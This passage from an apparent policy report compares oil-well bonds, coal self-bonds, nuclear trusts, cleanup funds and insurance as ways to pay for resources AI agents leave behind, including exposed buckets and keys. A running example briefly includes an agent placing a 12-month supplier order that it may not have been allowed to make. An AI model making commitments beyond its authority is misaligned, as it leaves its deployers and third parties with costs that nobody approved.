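Most of the wells owned by companies that left went to other owners. In the year the rule took effect, the smallest 60% of operators transferred 15.6% of their leases, compared with 9.0% in the years just before and after. For their most productive leases, the rate was 12.8%, compared with 3.9%. Transfers clustered around the month when the owner would have needed a bond.

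Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that this drop occurred among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

The drawback was a small loss of production. Output at the smallest four fifths of companies dropped by about 5% when they became subject to the rule, and most of that output moved to larger companies with better records. The production that disappeared was mainly high-cost, and its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

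The results for orphaned wells, violations and blowouts are weaker evidence than the result for output, because they compare Texas before and after the rule, and other things may have changed. Boomhower checked some of these results against Louisiana, which didn't change its rule at the same time. The effect on orphaned wells was almost the same. The drop in blowouts was smaller, at 51%, and this figure is quite uncertain because blowouts are rare.

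The count of orphaned wells comes from a 2014 list that leaves out wells the state had already plugged. The state had more time to plug wells orphaned before the rule, so the list probably misses more of those than of wells orphaned afterward. That would make the true decline larger than the measured one.

The bonds had this effect even though they were small, probably because sureties chose their customers. They based premiums on a company's ability to pay and its safety record, so companies with bad records faced high prices or couldn't get a bond. But screening with bonds this small didn't solve the problem. The Pulitzer Center reports that Texas still had about 6,000 wells on its abandoned list in 2021. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the bond amounts date from the early 1990s.

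Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from an orphaned well at $119,900 in 2012 dollars: $109,000 for groundwater contamination, $8,600 for the state's plugging bill and $2,300 for methane. The groundwater figure depends on bold assumptions about how often wells leak and how much people would pay for clean water. If it's even close, a bond that paid for plugging in full would still cover only a small part of the harm. A bond based on the cost of deleting an abandoned storage bucket would have the same problem, because the bucket costs almost nothing to delete but could leak thousands of customer records.

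### Federal bonds go up and may come down

The Bureau of Land Management oversees wells on federal land. In 2018 it held about $204 million in bonds for 96,199 wells, or $2,122 a well, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019). From the bureau's claims in bankruptcy cases, GAO estimated that cleaning up a well typically cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end. GAO could match about 80% of the wells to a bond. Even if every well cost only $20,000 to clean up, 84% of those bonds would be too small, and these inadequate bonds covered 99.5% of the matched wells.

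Most bonds were at the legal minimum, which the government had set in the 1950s and 1960s and never raised for inflation. The minimum also did not depend on the number of wells a bond covered, and one bond covered 6,654.

In April 2024 the bureau finalized a rule that raised the minimums steeply. In June 2026 it proposed returning to the old ones. Sauer, Morain and Buffa, lawyers who summarize the proposal, add that the bureau is asking whether to bring back nationwide bonds, which the 2024 rule abolished. The amounts per well below assume 10 wells on a lease bond and 49 on a statewide bond, the averages that GAO found in 2018:

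| Minimum bond | Before 2024 | 2024 rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Per well on the lease | $1,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 |
| All of an operator's wells in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Per well in the state | $510 | $10,204 | $510 |

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that monitors federal spending, the bureau has put the average cost of cleaning up a well at $71,000. So even the 2024 statewide minimum would cover only about a seventh of an average operator's cleanup costs.

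The Bureau of Land Management's formal proposal, *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), was open for comments until August 24, 2026. At the start of September, Watts Up With That?'s *Federal Oil and Gas Well Bonding* (2026), an opinion piece in favor of lower bonds, still described higher minimums as something that might take effect. The 2024 amounts remain the law unless a final rule replaces them, but the Bureau's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gives operators with older statewide bonds until June 22, 2027, to meet them. If the proposal becomes final before then, many operators will never have to post the higher amount.

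### The case against high bonds

The government's argument is mostly about cost. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the changes would reduce barriers to investment, according to World Oil's *DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal* (2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses in the federal government, notes that the bureau acknowledged small operators' concerns about the higher bond amounts.

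The bureau's own estimates give this some support. According to *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, by WORC, a group that opposes the change, the bureau estimates that lower bonds would save operators $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and cost the bureau and the public $1.3 million to $3.0 million. The analysis also lists a cost that it doesn't convert into dollars, so these figures don't settle whether the change is worthwhile.

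Few wells on federal land had become orphans under the old minimums. The bureau listed 296 in April 2019, about 0.3% of the total, though GAO found problems with the list. The bureau can also pursue past owners for duties that arose before they transferred a lease.

Industry also claims that high bonds can cause the failures they are meant to insure against. Suppose an operator has to raise its bond from $25,000 to $500,000, and the surety asks for half the increase as cash collateral. The operator has to find $237,500, which it can no longer spend on plugging wells. If it can't find the money and closes, the government is left with the old $25,000 bond and all the wells. Watts Up With That? says some operators already couldn't cope with tighter state rules. Gilstrap (2025), who advises energy companies on insurance, warns in *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could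 Mean for Operators* that more wells could be orphaned.

Small operators may not be able to buy a bond at a reasonable price. Supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the Texas rule made this complaint, according to the Texas House Research Organization. A bond's price also includes the surety's cost of checking the operator, so the price can exclude a company that would have made a profit and cleaned up after itself.

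Texas is the best test of the claim about failures. More companies left there, but fewer wells became orphans. However, the Texas bonds were small compared with the cost of plugging. A twentyfold increase is a much bigger shock for a company whose wells are nearly exhausted, and some defaults seem likely. On Resources Radio, Sarah Armitage argued for adequate assurance from the start of a well's life. A company can then include the cost in its decision to drill, and pay it while the well still earns money.

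Lower bonds also move the risk to people who live near the wells. Ranchers in Wyoming have objected to the proposed minimums, according to *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* (Bolster, 2026).

### Coal's promises and nuclear trusts

American coal companies used to avoid the cost of bonds by guaranteeing their own cleanup. A 1977 law requires them to restore the land they mine, and lets states accept this guarantee, called a self-bond, from a company that passes certain financial tests. A self-bond costs the company almost nothing and works as long as the company is financially healthy.

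Then demand for coal collapsed. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds. Wyoming had accepted $411 million of Alpha's self-bonds, and settled for a $61 million priority claim during the bankruptcy. For months, the states had little more than bankrupt companies' promises to pay for cleanup. They avoided the worst outcome because the big companies reorganized and kept mining, and Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with other guarantees.

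The financial tests assessed each company separately, but the fall in demand hit them all. A large AI developer or cloud company might offer a similar self-bond, a guarantee of cleanup for its customers backed by its own balance sheet. That guarantee would be weakest in a slump that bankrupted many of those customers at once.

Nuclear power plants use a safer method. The owner of an American reactor must show that it will have enough money to dismantle the reactor, and most owners do so with a trust fund legally separate from the company. The owner pays in while the plant is running, often from a charge on customers' electricity bills, and reports the fund's balance at least every two years. A formula based on the reactor's type and size sets the minimum. For a large reactor, it starts at $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the type, and the owner adjusts that figure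 for the rising cost of labor, energy and waste disposal.

A trust can still fall short if the plant closes early or the trust's investments lose value, as many did in 2008. But the owner can't spend the money on anything else, and most of it is there when the plant closes.

A reactor has decades of steady revenue to fill its fund, and an oil well has at least a few good years, but an agent's task may last only an afternoon. A trust for agents would have to collect a small fee from each task or each month of use, so a new firm's fund would be almost empty when its first agent left something to clean up.

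### Escrow, collateral and underwriting for agents

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a more immediate form of assurance, called the Agentic Risk Standard. It is a set of rules for paying an agent's provider and compensating the customer if the job goes wrong. Their example is a customer who wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars:

1. The customer and the provider sign an agreement that sets out the task, a $2 fee, the deadlines and how to judge success.
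2. The customer puts the fee in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone.
3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter estimates the risk, then quotes a premium of 20 cents and asks for $1 of collateral.
4. The customer pays the premium and the provider locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the customer can still go ahead without cover.
5. The provider receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
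6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the customer gets the fee back and can claim the loss up to the policy's limit. The provider may lose its collateral.

For a job such as writing a report, where the customer risks only the fee, escrow is enough.

Hua and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. The simulated underwriter asks for more collateral as its estimate of the risk rises, and sets its premium like this:

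premium = estimated chance of failure × money not covered by collateral × (1 + markup)

For a $100 job with a 10% chance of failure, $30 of collateral and a 20% markup, the premium would be 10% × ($100 − $30) × 1.2, or $8.40.

With accurate estimates and no markup, 45% of jobs were covered and customers' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost 1,412. A 10% markup was enough to make the underwriter profitable. With a 100% markup, 13% of jobs were covered and customers' losses fell by 24%. Collateral also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which prevented about 12% to 23% of failures whatever the markup.

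The underwriter's mistakes mattered more. When it missed every risky job, its premiums were so low that 82% of jobs had cover. Customers' losses fell by as much as 91%, and the underwriter lost 67,483. The simulated underwriter keeps paying claims no matter how much it loses. A real one would run out of money and become judgment-proof too, leaving its customers' claims unpaid.

Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as minimal and didn't try to match real failure rates. They think estimating risk is harder than moving the money, and they are probably right, because nobody has good figures for how often agents leave things behind, let alone how often those things cause harm.

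The standard also works better for failures that an evaluator can detect quickly. An evaluator can check a currency exchange within minutes, but the database in this report's running example would pass its evaluation on the first day, and the provider would get its collateral back while the storage bucket, access key and nightly job still existed. The agreement would need to include cleanup as a condition, and the provider should get some of its collateral back only later.

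### What insurance covers now

Insurers have both extended and restricted cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion for some policies covering professionals and company directors. Because insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, two firms that run the same agent may have very different cover.

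Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A forgotten bucket might not count as poor performance, since the agent did move the database.

Cyber insurance is the most natural fit for a leak of customer records, but these policies commonly pay only if someone discovers the breach or makes a claim while the policy is in force. An insolvent firm stops paying premiums, so its cover could well end before a thief finds the storage bucket. To cover what agents leave behind, the policy should continue for a fixed period after the firm closes, with the premium paid in advance.

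A host or customer also needs to know that the cover is real. A certificate can be out of date, or its issuer can be impossible to find, as with the Bureau of Indian Affairs' bond in Utah. A host could verify insurance if it could ask the insurer, before an agent creates anything, whether the policy is active, what it covers and how much cover is left. Hua and colleagues include an optional vault in which the underwriter locks up its reserves, so eligible claims can be paid automatically. This would also make it harder for an underwriter to promise more than it has.

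### How large a deposit should be

A simple way to size a deposit is to estimate the cost of whatever the agent misses:

deposit = items created × share missed × (removal cost + expected harm per missed item)

Suppose a firm's agents create 1,000 items a year and miss 5% of them, which leaves 50. Finding and removing each one takes an employee an hour, at $40. The figures are made up, but they show how the calculation behaves:

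| Missed items | Number | Chance that each causes harm | Cost if it does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage and servers | 40 | 100% | $20 in fees | $800 |
| Keys with narrow access | 8 | 1% | $5,000 | $400 |
| Buckets or keys that expose customer records | 2 | 2% | $500,000 | $20,000 |

Removal costs $2,000 and the expected harm is $21,200, so the deposit is $23,200. The two dangerous items account for 94% of the expected harm, although they are 4% of what the agents missed.

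The size of the deposit therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of a leak, which nobody knows. If that chance is 0.2% instead of 2%, the deposit falls from $23,200 to $5,200. Neither amount would cover a leak. In about 96 years out of 100, there will be no leak and most of the $23,200 will sit unused. In the other four, the firm will owe at least $500,000, and the deposit will cover less than 5% of it.

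Insurance is a much better way than deposits to pay for rare disasters. A thousand firms like this one would have about 40 leaks a year in total. If each firm paid a premium of $20,000, plus a share of the insurer's costs, the insurer could pay for every leak in full in an average year. The deposit would then only have to cover removal and small fees.

With this smaller deposit, as with wells, a firm that cares only about money will clean up if the refund exceeds the cost of the work. Deleting a bucket costs a few cents while the agent still has its name, so a one-dollar refund would be enough. Once the name is lost, the work costs $40, so a deposit of slightly more than $40 per item would give the firm a reason to clean up in both cases.

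The 1,000 items don't all exist at once. If each lasts a week, only about 19 exist at any time, and the firm has less than $800 tied up. This is an advantage over wells, where an operator's money can be tied up for decades. The objection that assurance deprives small companies of capital is therefore much weaker for short-lived things that are cheap to remove. It still applies to the insurance, since a $20,000 premium could easily be more than a small firm spends on its agents.

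Charging the same deposit for everything would repeat one of the blanket bond's mistakes. A key to customer records should require a far larger deposit than an empty folder, partly to encourage the agent to choose the folder. Very small or isolated items could be exempt, because handling their deposits would cost more than it was worth.

### Who posts it, and when it comes back

The deployer should normally post the deposit, because it decides what the agent may do and can have the leftovers removed. The host can collect the deposit most easily, since it already bills the deployer and keeps count of what exists on its systems. But a host that could keep unclaimed deposits would profit from customers who didn't clean up. The money would be better held in a separate trust or escrow account, with forfeited deposits spent only on cleanup. Keeping it out of the deployer's accounts also makes it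 much harder for a liquidator to use it to pay other creditors.

A developer could post the assurance itself and include the cost in the price of its model. This would be simpler for small firms, but careful and careless deployers would pay the same amount unless the developer adjusted prices for each firm's record. Sureties in Texas sorted firms in this way, which may have been the most valuable thing about the bonds.

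The timing of refunds also matters. The Bureau of Land Management returns a statewide bond only after approving the cleanup of everything the bond covers, so an operator that plugs 48 of its 49 wells gets nothing back. GAO suggested bonds that grow with each new well and shrink as the operator cleans up. For agents, software could refund the deposit for each item separately.

Most refunds could be triggered automatically by a verified close-out. The host confirms that a bucket, key or job is gone, checks again a week later in case a delayed request has recreated it, and then has the money released from escrow. Firms should also get the refund if they hand an item over to someone who agrees to look after it. Otherwise they will have a financial reason to delete things that people need.

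The supplier's 12-month order can't be handled this way. No host can confirm that the commitment has ended, so the refund would have to wait until the supplier agreed in writing or the contract ended. The amount at stake is also the value of the order, not the cost of a deletion. Limiting how much the agent may commit to spend would probably be cheaper than requiring a deposit.

Automatic checks also can't detect a copy of the records in an account the deployer doesn't know about. Holding back part of the deposit for a few months would leave some money for late discoveries, though not much. No deposit exists for anything agents left behind before the rule began, just as nobody posted a bond for most of the wells now orphaned.

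## Cleanup funds for things without an owner

If a well's owner is gone and didn't leave a bond large enough to pay for plugging it, the well stays open unless somebody else pays. Governments have set up cleanup funds for such cases. These funds collect money from a large group, such as all oil companies or all taxpayers, and spend it on sites where nobody liable can pay.

### How a fund works

After a well's owner fails, Alberta's regulator declares the well an orphan and passes it to the Orphan Well Association, which is independent of the government. The association seals the well, removes the equipment and restores the land. It claims any deposit the failed company left and bills solvent companies that owned a share of the well. Most of the remaining money comes from a yearly levy on the province's oil and gas companies.

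*The Orphan Well Association Annual Report 2025/2026* (Yewchuk, 2026) reports that the association took in just over C$193 million in the year to March 2026. Of this, C$144 million came from the levy and about C$20 million from recovered deposits, so only around a tenth was money that failed companies had set aside.

Funds can rarely afford to clean up every site at once, so they have to rank them. Under Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores four routes by which waste can reach people, each from 0 to 100, and combines them:

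site score = √((groundwater² + surface water² + soil² + air²) ÷ 4)

A site generally needs 28.5 points to join the national priority list. One that scores 57 for groundwater and zero for the other three routes gets exactly 28.5, while a simple average would give it 14.25. One serious danger can therefore be enough to list a site, even if the other routes are harmless. The EPA can then order the responsible companies to clean up the site, or do the work itself and sue them for the cost.

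### Who pays

An industry levy makes the companies that profit from an activity pay to clean up after it, but it has to raise enough to keep up with the sites that failed companies leave behind. Alberta's association sealed 721 wells in 2025/26, according to The Narwhal, and still had 4,200 waiting at the end of the year. A week later it received another 2,980 from a single failed company, Long Run Exploration. Yewchuk puts the backlog in July 2026 at 7,302 wells and C$1.66 billion, compared with an estimated C$650 million to C$700 million in 2021. Sealing them all at the 2025/26 pace would take about ten years, even if no other company failed.

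Yewchuk, a critic of the regulator, argues that companies accepted the levy in exchange for light rules on selling wells, and that those rules helped create the orphans. Yewchuk wants the fund to work like insurance, collecting money now for future failures instead of paying off past ones. The levy will rise by 7% to C$154.6 million, but a fall in oil prices could produce more orphans and leave fewer companies to pay for them.

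Since 1977, American coal companies have paid a fee on every ton they mine to clean up mines abandoned before that year's cleanup law. Congress approved the fee for 15 years and has since renewed it eight times, most recently until September 2034, according to *Reclaiming Abandoned Mine Lands*, a page from OSMRE, the federal agency that oversees coal mine cleanup. OSMRE (2026) reports $14.4 billion in fees and investment earnings, of which Congress has not yet released $3.0 billion. Some of the rest went to miners' health and retirement plans. States and tribes have received more than $6.5 billion, under a formula that OSMRE says depends on how much coal each has produced. Such a formula is easy to apply, but it doesn't necessarily send money to the most dangerous mines.

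The coal backlog has grown too. *The Abandoned Mine Reclamation Fund*, from the Congressional Research Service, put the unfunded cost at $12.4 billion. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026), which campaigns for mine cleanup, now puts the cost at nearly $15 billion as states update their records. Congress added $11.3 billion of general tax money in 2021, but has since moved $500 million of it to wildfire management and the Forest Service.

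Superfund shows what happens when a levy lapses. It was first funded largely by taxes on crude oil, chemicals and, later, corporate income, which expired at the end of 1995. The fund had spent nearly all its savings by 2003, and the program then depended mostly on general taxes. GAO reported in 2015 that, adjusted for inflation, yearly appropriations had fallen from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, and that the EPA had delayed about a third of the new projects that were ready to start. Congress brought back the chemical taxes in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023.

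General taxation can raise a large sum quickly and pay for damage by companies that disappeared a century ago. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $4.275 billion for orphaned wells on state and private land, $250 million for federal land and waters, and $150 million for tribal land. The Interior Department had distributed about $1.85 billion by September 2025. States had plugged 10,257 wells with the money by June 2025. Federal agencies had plugged 231 wells and tribal programs had plugged 30 by September 2025.

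Newly orphaned wells have offset much of this work. S&P Global's *US releases more funding to tackle growing inventory* (2026) reports that Ohio sealed 480 wells in 2025 but added 921 to its list. Louisiana sealed nearly 600 over two years, then added 1,128 in 2025 alone. Texas had a record 12,345 orphaned wells in May 2026.

The Trump administration also delayed the money. It first froze the state grants, and made $2 billion available only in May 2026. It has yet to offer $700 million meant for states that improve their plugging standards and programs. These grants may be the most useful part of the law, since they could reduce the number of wells orphaned in the future.

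### What plugging a well is worth

Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, studied 2,158 sites in Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Texas and West Virginia. The first round of federal grants paid for most of the decommissioning. They took costs from state records, matched them with data on each well's depth and age, and estimated how much decommissioning reduced methane emissions and raised land values.

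Sites cost $67,000 on average, but the median was about $35,000 because a few cost more than $1 million. Each additional foot of depth was associated with costs $4 to $5 higher. Each extra well in a contract was associated with costs around $700 lower per well, which is a reason to plug wells in batches. At the average cost, the entire $4.7 billion would pay for about 70,000 wells, or half the wells states had documented by 2023.

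To value the methane, Raimi and Cilento used 110 wells where inspectors had measured the leak. The median was about 2 grams an hour and the average was 91, because two wells accounted for roughly two thirds of the total. They multiplied the methane that plugging prevented by the EPA's estimates of the damage that methane does. The answer depends on how quickly the leaks would have shrunk, and how long they would have lasted if nobody had plugged the wells with this money:

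| Leaks would have lasted | Benefit if they shrink 6.4% a year | Benefit if they shrink 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $1.4 million | $1.7 million |
| 25 years | $2.7 million | $4.9 million |
| 50 years | $3.4 million | $9.3 million |

Plugging these wells cost $5.9 million, so the methane reductions alone justified the expense only in the most favorable case. But the five worst wells were all worth plugging, and plugging two of them paid for itself within a year. Plugging the median well cost about $8,000 and, assuming the faster decline, prevented only $762 of damage over 50 years.

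Raimi and Cilento assumed that each cleanup restored up to two acres, and valued those acres at the average price of nearby land because they had no land prices from before and after the work. This adds $29 million, a high estimate because it treats the land around an unplugged well as worthless.

They estimate total benefits of $30 million to $40 million against costs of $145 million. But they count methane from only the 110 measured wells, and harm to health and groundwater only to the extent that it lowers land prices. Boomhower roughly estimates groundwater damage at $109,000 per orphaned well, which alone would exceed the average cost of plugging. Whether the benefits of plugging exceed its cost on average therefore depends heavily on groundwater damage, for which the evidence is poor.

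A fund should rank wells by how much harm plugging them prevents per dollar, which would put a few very leaky wells far ahead of the rest. States typically rank wells by the danger to health and groundwater, but leave out methane because they haven't measured it. The Interior Department cut its requirements for methane measurements in 2025, which will make good choices harder. Ranking by land value would also raise the measured benefits, but would favor wells near wealthier households.

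The number of wells plugged is a poor measure of a fund's success. Alberta's association sealed more wells in 2025/26 than the year before, and spent less, by concentrating on wells that were cheap to seal. That may have been sensible, but fund managers who want a high count have a reason to leave difficult wells until last.

### Whether funds make people careless

A fund may lead others to do less. Raimi and Cilento note that states plugged roughly 4,000 wells with their own money in 2020 and fewer than 2,000 in 2023, so federal money may have partly replaced state money. The more common objection is that owners will take less care if a fund pays for their accidents.

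The best test comes from underground fuel tanks at places such as gas stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that covered cleanup and damage to third parties. Fuel taxes paid for most of it, and owners typically paid a flat fee of around $100 a tank each year, however old or rusty the tank was.

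By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois couldn't pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made tank owners buy private insurance from July 1995. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using records of about 236,000 tanks:

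| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell more than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

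Sites closed at about the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so a general decline in gas stations doesn't explain the difference. About half of Michigan's advantage came from sites that stayed open throughout. The number of tanks more than 20 years old at these sites stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The rest of the advantage came from sites that eventually closed, because the leakiest ones closed sooner in Michigan.

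The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve as every state worked toward a 1998 federal deadline for upgrades. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,000.

Only one state made the switch, and something else could have changed there at the same time. Installation dates were missing for 14% of Michigan's tanks and 53% of Illinois's, which makes the comparisons by age less reliable. Privately insured owners may have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down, although Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because inspections and heavy fines made hiding a leak risky.

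Michigan later went back to a state fund. By 2018 it was spending $20 million a year from a one-cent-a-gallon fuel fee to reimburse tank cleanups, according to slides by Reisner (2018), who ran the state's tank authority.

Tank funds also differ from orphan funds in that they pay for the leaks of owners who are still in business, which directly saves those owners money. An orphan fund pays only after the owner has failed and has little left to save. With an orphan fund, the greater danger is that regulators will rely on it and stop demanding deposits, which is roughly what Yewchuk accuses Alberta of doing.

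The Michigan result is a stronger argument against flat fees than against public funds, because a fund could also charge more for old single-walled tanks, as the insurer did.

### Cleaning up before settling blame

Waiting to establish who is at fault can be expensive. Cleaning up a small tank leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 in the early to mid-1990s, but a leak that nobody fixes tends to grow, and can spread until a town has to close its drinking-water wells. If an $80,000 cleanup became 20% more expensive each year, waiting five years for a lawsuit to end would raise the bill to about $199,000.

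Yin and colleagues quote William Foskett, an EPA official, who called assured money for cleanup "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice". A fund that refuses to pay for a careless owner's leak also harms the neighbors. It can avoid this by paying for the cleanup first and pursuing the owner afterwards, as Superfund does.

Herrera (2026), in *Osage Nation speeds up orphan well cleanup as federal oversight recedes*, reports that a federal policy change lets the Osage Nation, in Oklahoma, plug abandoned wells more quickly but raises questions about who is ultimately responsible for them.

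The case for acting first is even stronger for the storage bucket in the database example. Sealing a leaking tank late still keeps the remaining fuel from escaping, but deleting the bucket can't recover customer records that a thief has already copied. Blocking public access takes seconds and is easy to reverse, so a host can do it immediately and settle who pays later.

### What already happens without the owner's consent

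Online services already clean up some leftovers without asking the owner. GitHub, where programmers publish and share code, runs a program for keys that people have posted by mistake:

1. A company that issues keys tells GitHub what its keys look like.
2. GitHub scans public code for anything that matches.
3. It sends each match to the company that issued the key.
4. That company checks whether the key is real, then revokes it or warns the owner.

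Cloud companies can respond to exposed keys without deciding who was careless. Google's cloud service disables certain exposed keys by default, while AWS blocks some of the most dangerous uses of an exposed key and notifies the customer. AWS's approach is less likely to break a working program.

These scans miss the access key in the database example if it sits in a private settings file. An idle limit would probably work better for that key. GitHub, for example, removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, even if they were never exposed. But the nightly job could defeat this limit by using the key, as it could with a lease.

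Hosts can also stop strangers from registering abandoned names. AWS did this for the 150 bucket names that watchTowr had registered, but only after watchTowr demonstrated the danger. Microsoft's cloud service routinely stops other customers from immediately reusing the web address of a deleted app. Reserving a name costs a host almost nothing, so it could become standard practice for buckets too.

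Unpaid bills trigger a cruder form of cleanup. Cloud companies commonly suspend customers who stop paying and eventually delete their data. AWS, for example, deletes what remains in an account 90 days after it is closed. An insolvent firm's storage bucket may therefore disappear without anyone looking for it, whereas an orphaned well stays in the ground. But deletion may come too late to prevent a leak, or may destroy records that a liquidator needs. It also won't happen while the provider can still charge a forgotten credit card.

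Governments have occasionally done such work themselves. In 2021 hackers broke into thousands of email servers and left behind small programs that let them return. Many owners removed these programs, but hundreds of American servers still had them weeks later. The FBI got a court's permission to delete the programs remotely, and tried to notify the owners afterwards. It didn't fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or search for other malicious software. This narrow scope made the operation easier to justify, but left both tasks to the owners.

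### Who could run a fund for agents

There is no well-known cleanup fund for what AI agents leave behind, although somebody may have proposed one. The nearest proposals would pay for harm, but wouldn't find things like forgotten storage buckets before they cause it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a fund for robot damage that insurance didn't cover. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed that governments insure AI developers against catastrophic losses in return for fees based on risk.

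Such work could fall to the hosts, to a body that an industry levy pays for, or to a public agency. They could reach different things:

| Residual state | Host-run sweep | Body funded by a levy | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored resource | Can find, block and delete it on the host's own systems | Can work out who needs it, if the host cooperates | Can order a host to block or preserve it, if the law allows |
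| Credential | Can revoke keys the host issued | Can search for exposed keys and alert the issuers | Can order an issuer to revoke it, if the law allows |
| Running or scheduled process | Can stop it on the host's machines | Can trace it across several hosts, with their help | Can remove it from a private computer with a court's permission |
| Commitment | Can't find or cancel it | Can compensate the other party | Can compensate the other party or help settle a dispute |

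Host-run sweeps are the quickest and cheapest option, because the host already has a list of what exists and can block it. But each host sees only its own systems and earns money from storage that customers forget. It could also lose customers by deleting the wrong thing, so it will probably leave doubtful items alone.

A levy could pay people to investigate those doubtful items. Suppose agents create 100 million items a year and miss 5% of them, and 2% of the missed items belong to firms that then fail. That leaves 100,000 orphans. At $40 each, finding and removing them would cost $4 million, or 4 cents per item created.

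The fund could start with the most dangerous orphans. In the deposit example, 4% of the missed items exposed customer records and accounted for 94% of the expected harm. With the same proportions, removing the 4,000 most dangerous orphans would cost $160,000. As with leaky wells, the difficulty is identifying them cheaply. A label with a purpose and an expiry date would help, as would a quick check of whether strangers can open the storage bucket.

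A flat levy would repeat the mistake of the tank funds, since a firm whose agents clean up would pay as much per item as one whose agents don't. Hosts could charge less for an item with an expiry date, as the insurer did for a double-walled tank, and charge a higher rate to customers with many abandoned items. The levy would still not cover agents that run entirely on a firm's own computers, because there would be no host to collect it.

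A public agency has the strongest legal powers and can act when hosts refuse to. It is probably too slow to check millions of short-lived items, and people may reasonably object to a government searching private accounts for leftovers. Its powers also stop at the border, while a single task may use hosts in several countries. It would better suit a small number of serious cases, such as a storage bucket of medical records whose owner and host have both failed.

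Commitments are the least suited to a cleanup fund. A fund could pay the supplier for the cancelled 12-month order, but suppliers would then have less reason to check whether an agent was allowed to make such a commitment. If a fund covered these losses at all, it could pay only part of each claim, and only if the supplier had asked for a purchase order number before accepting the order.
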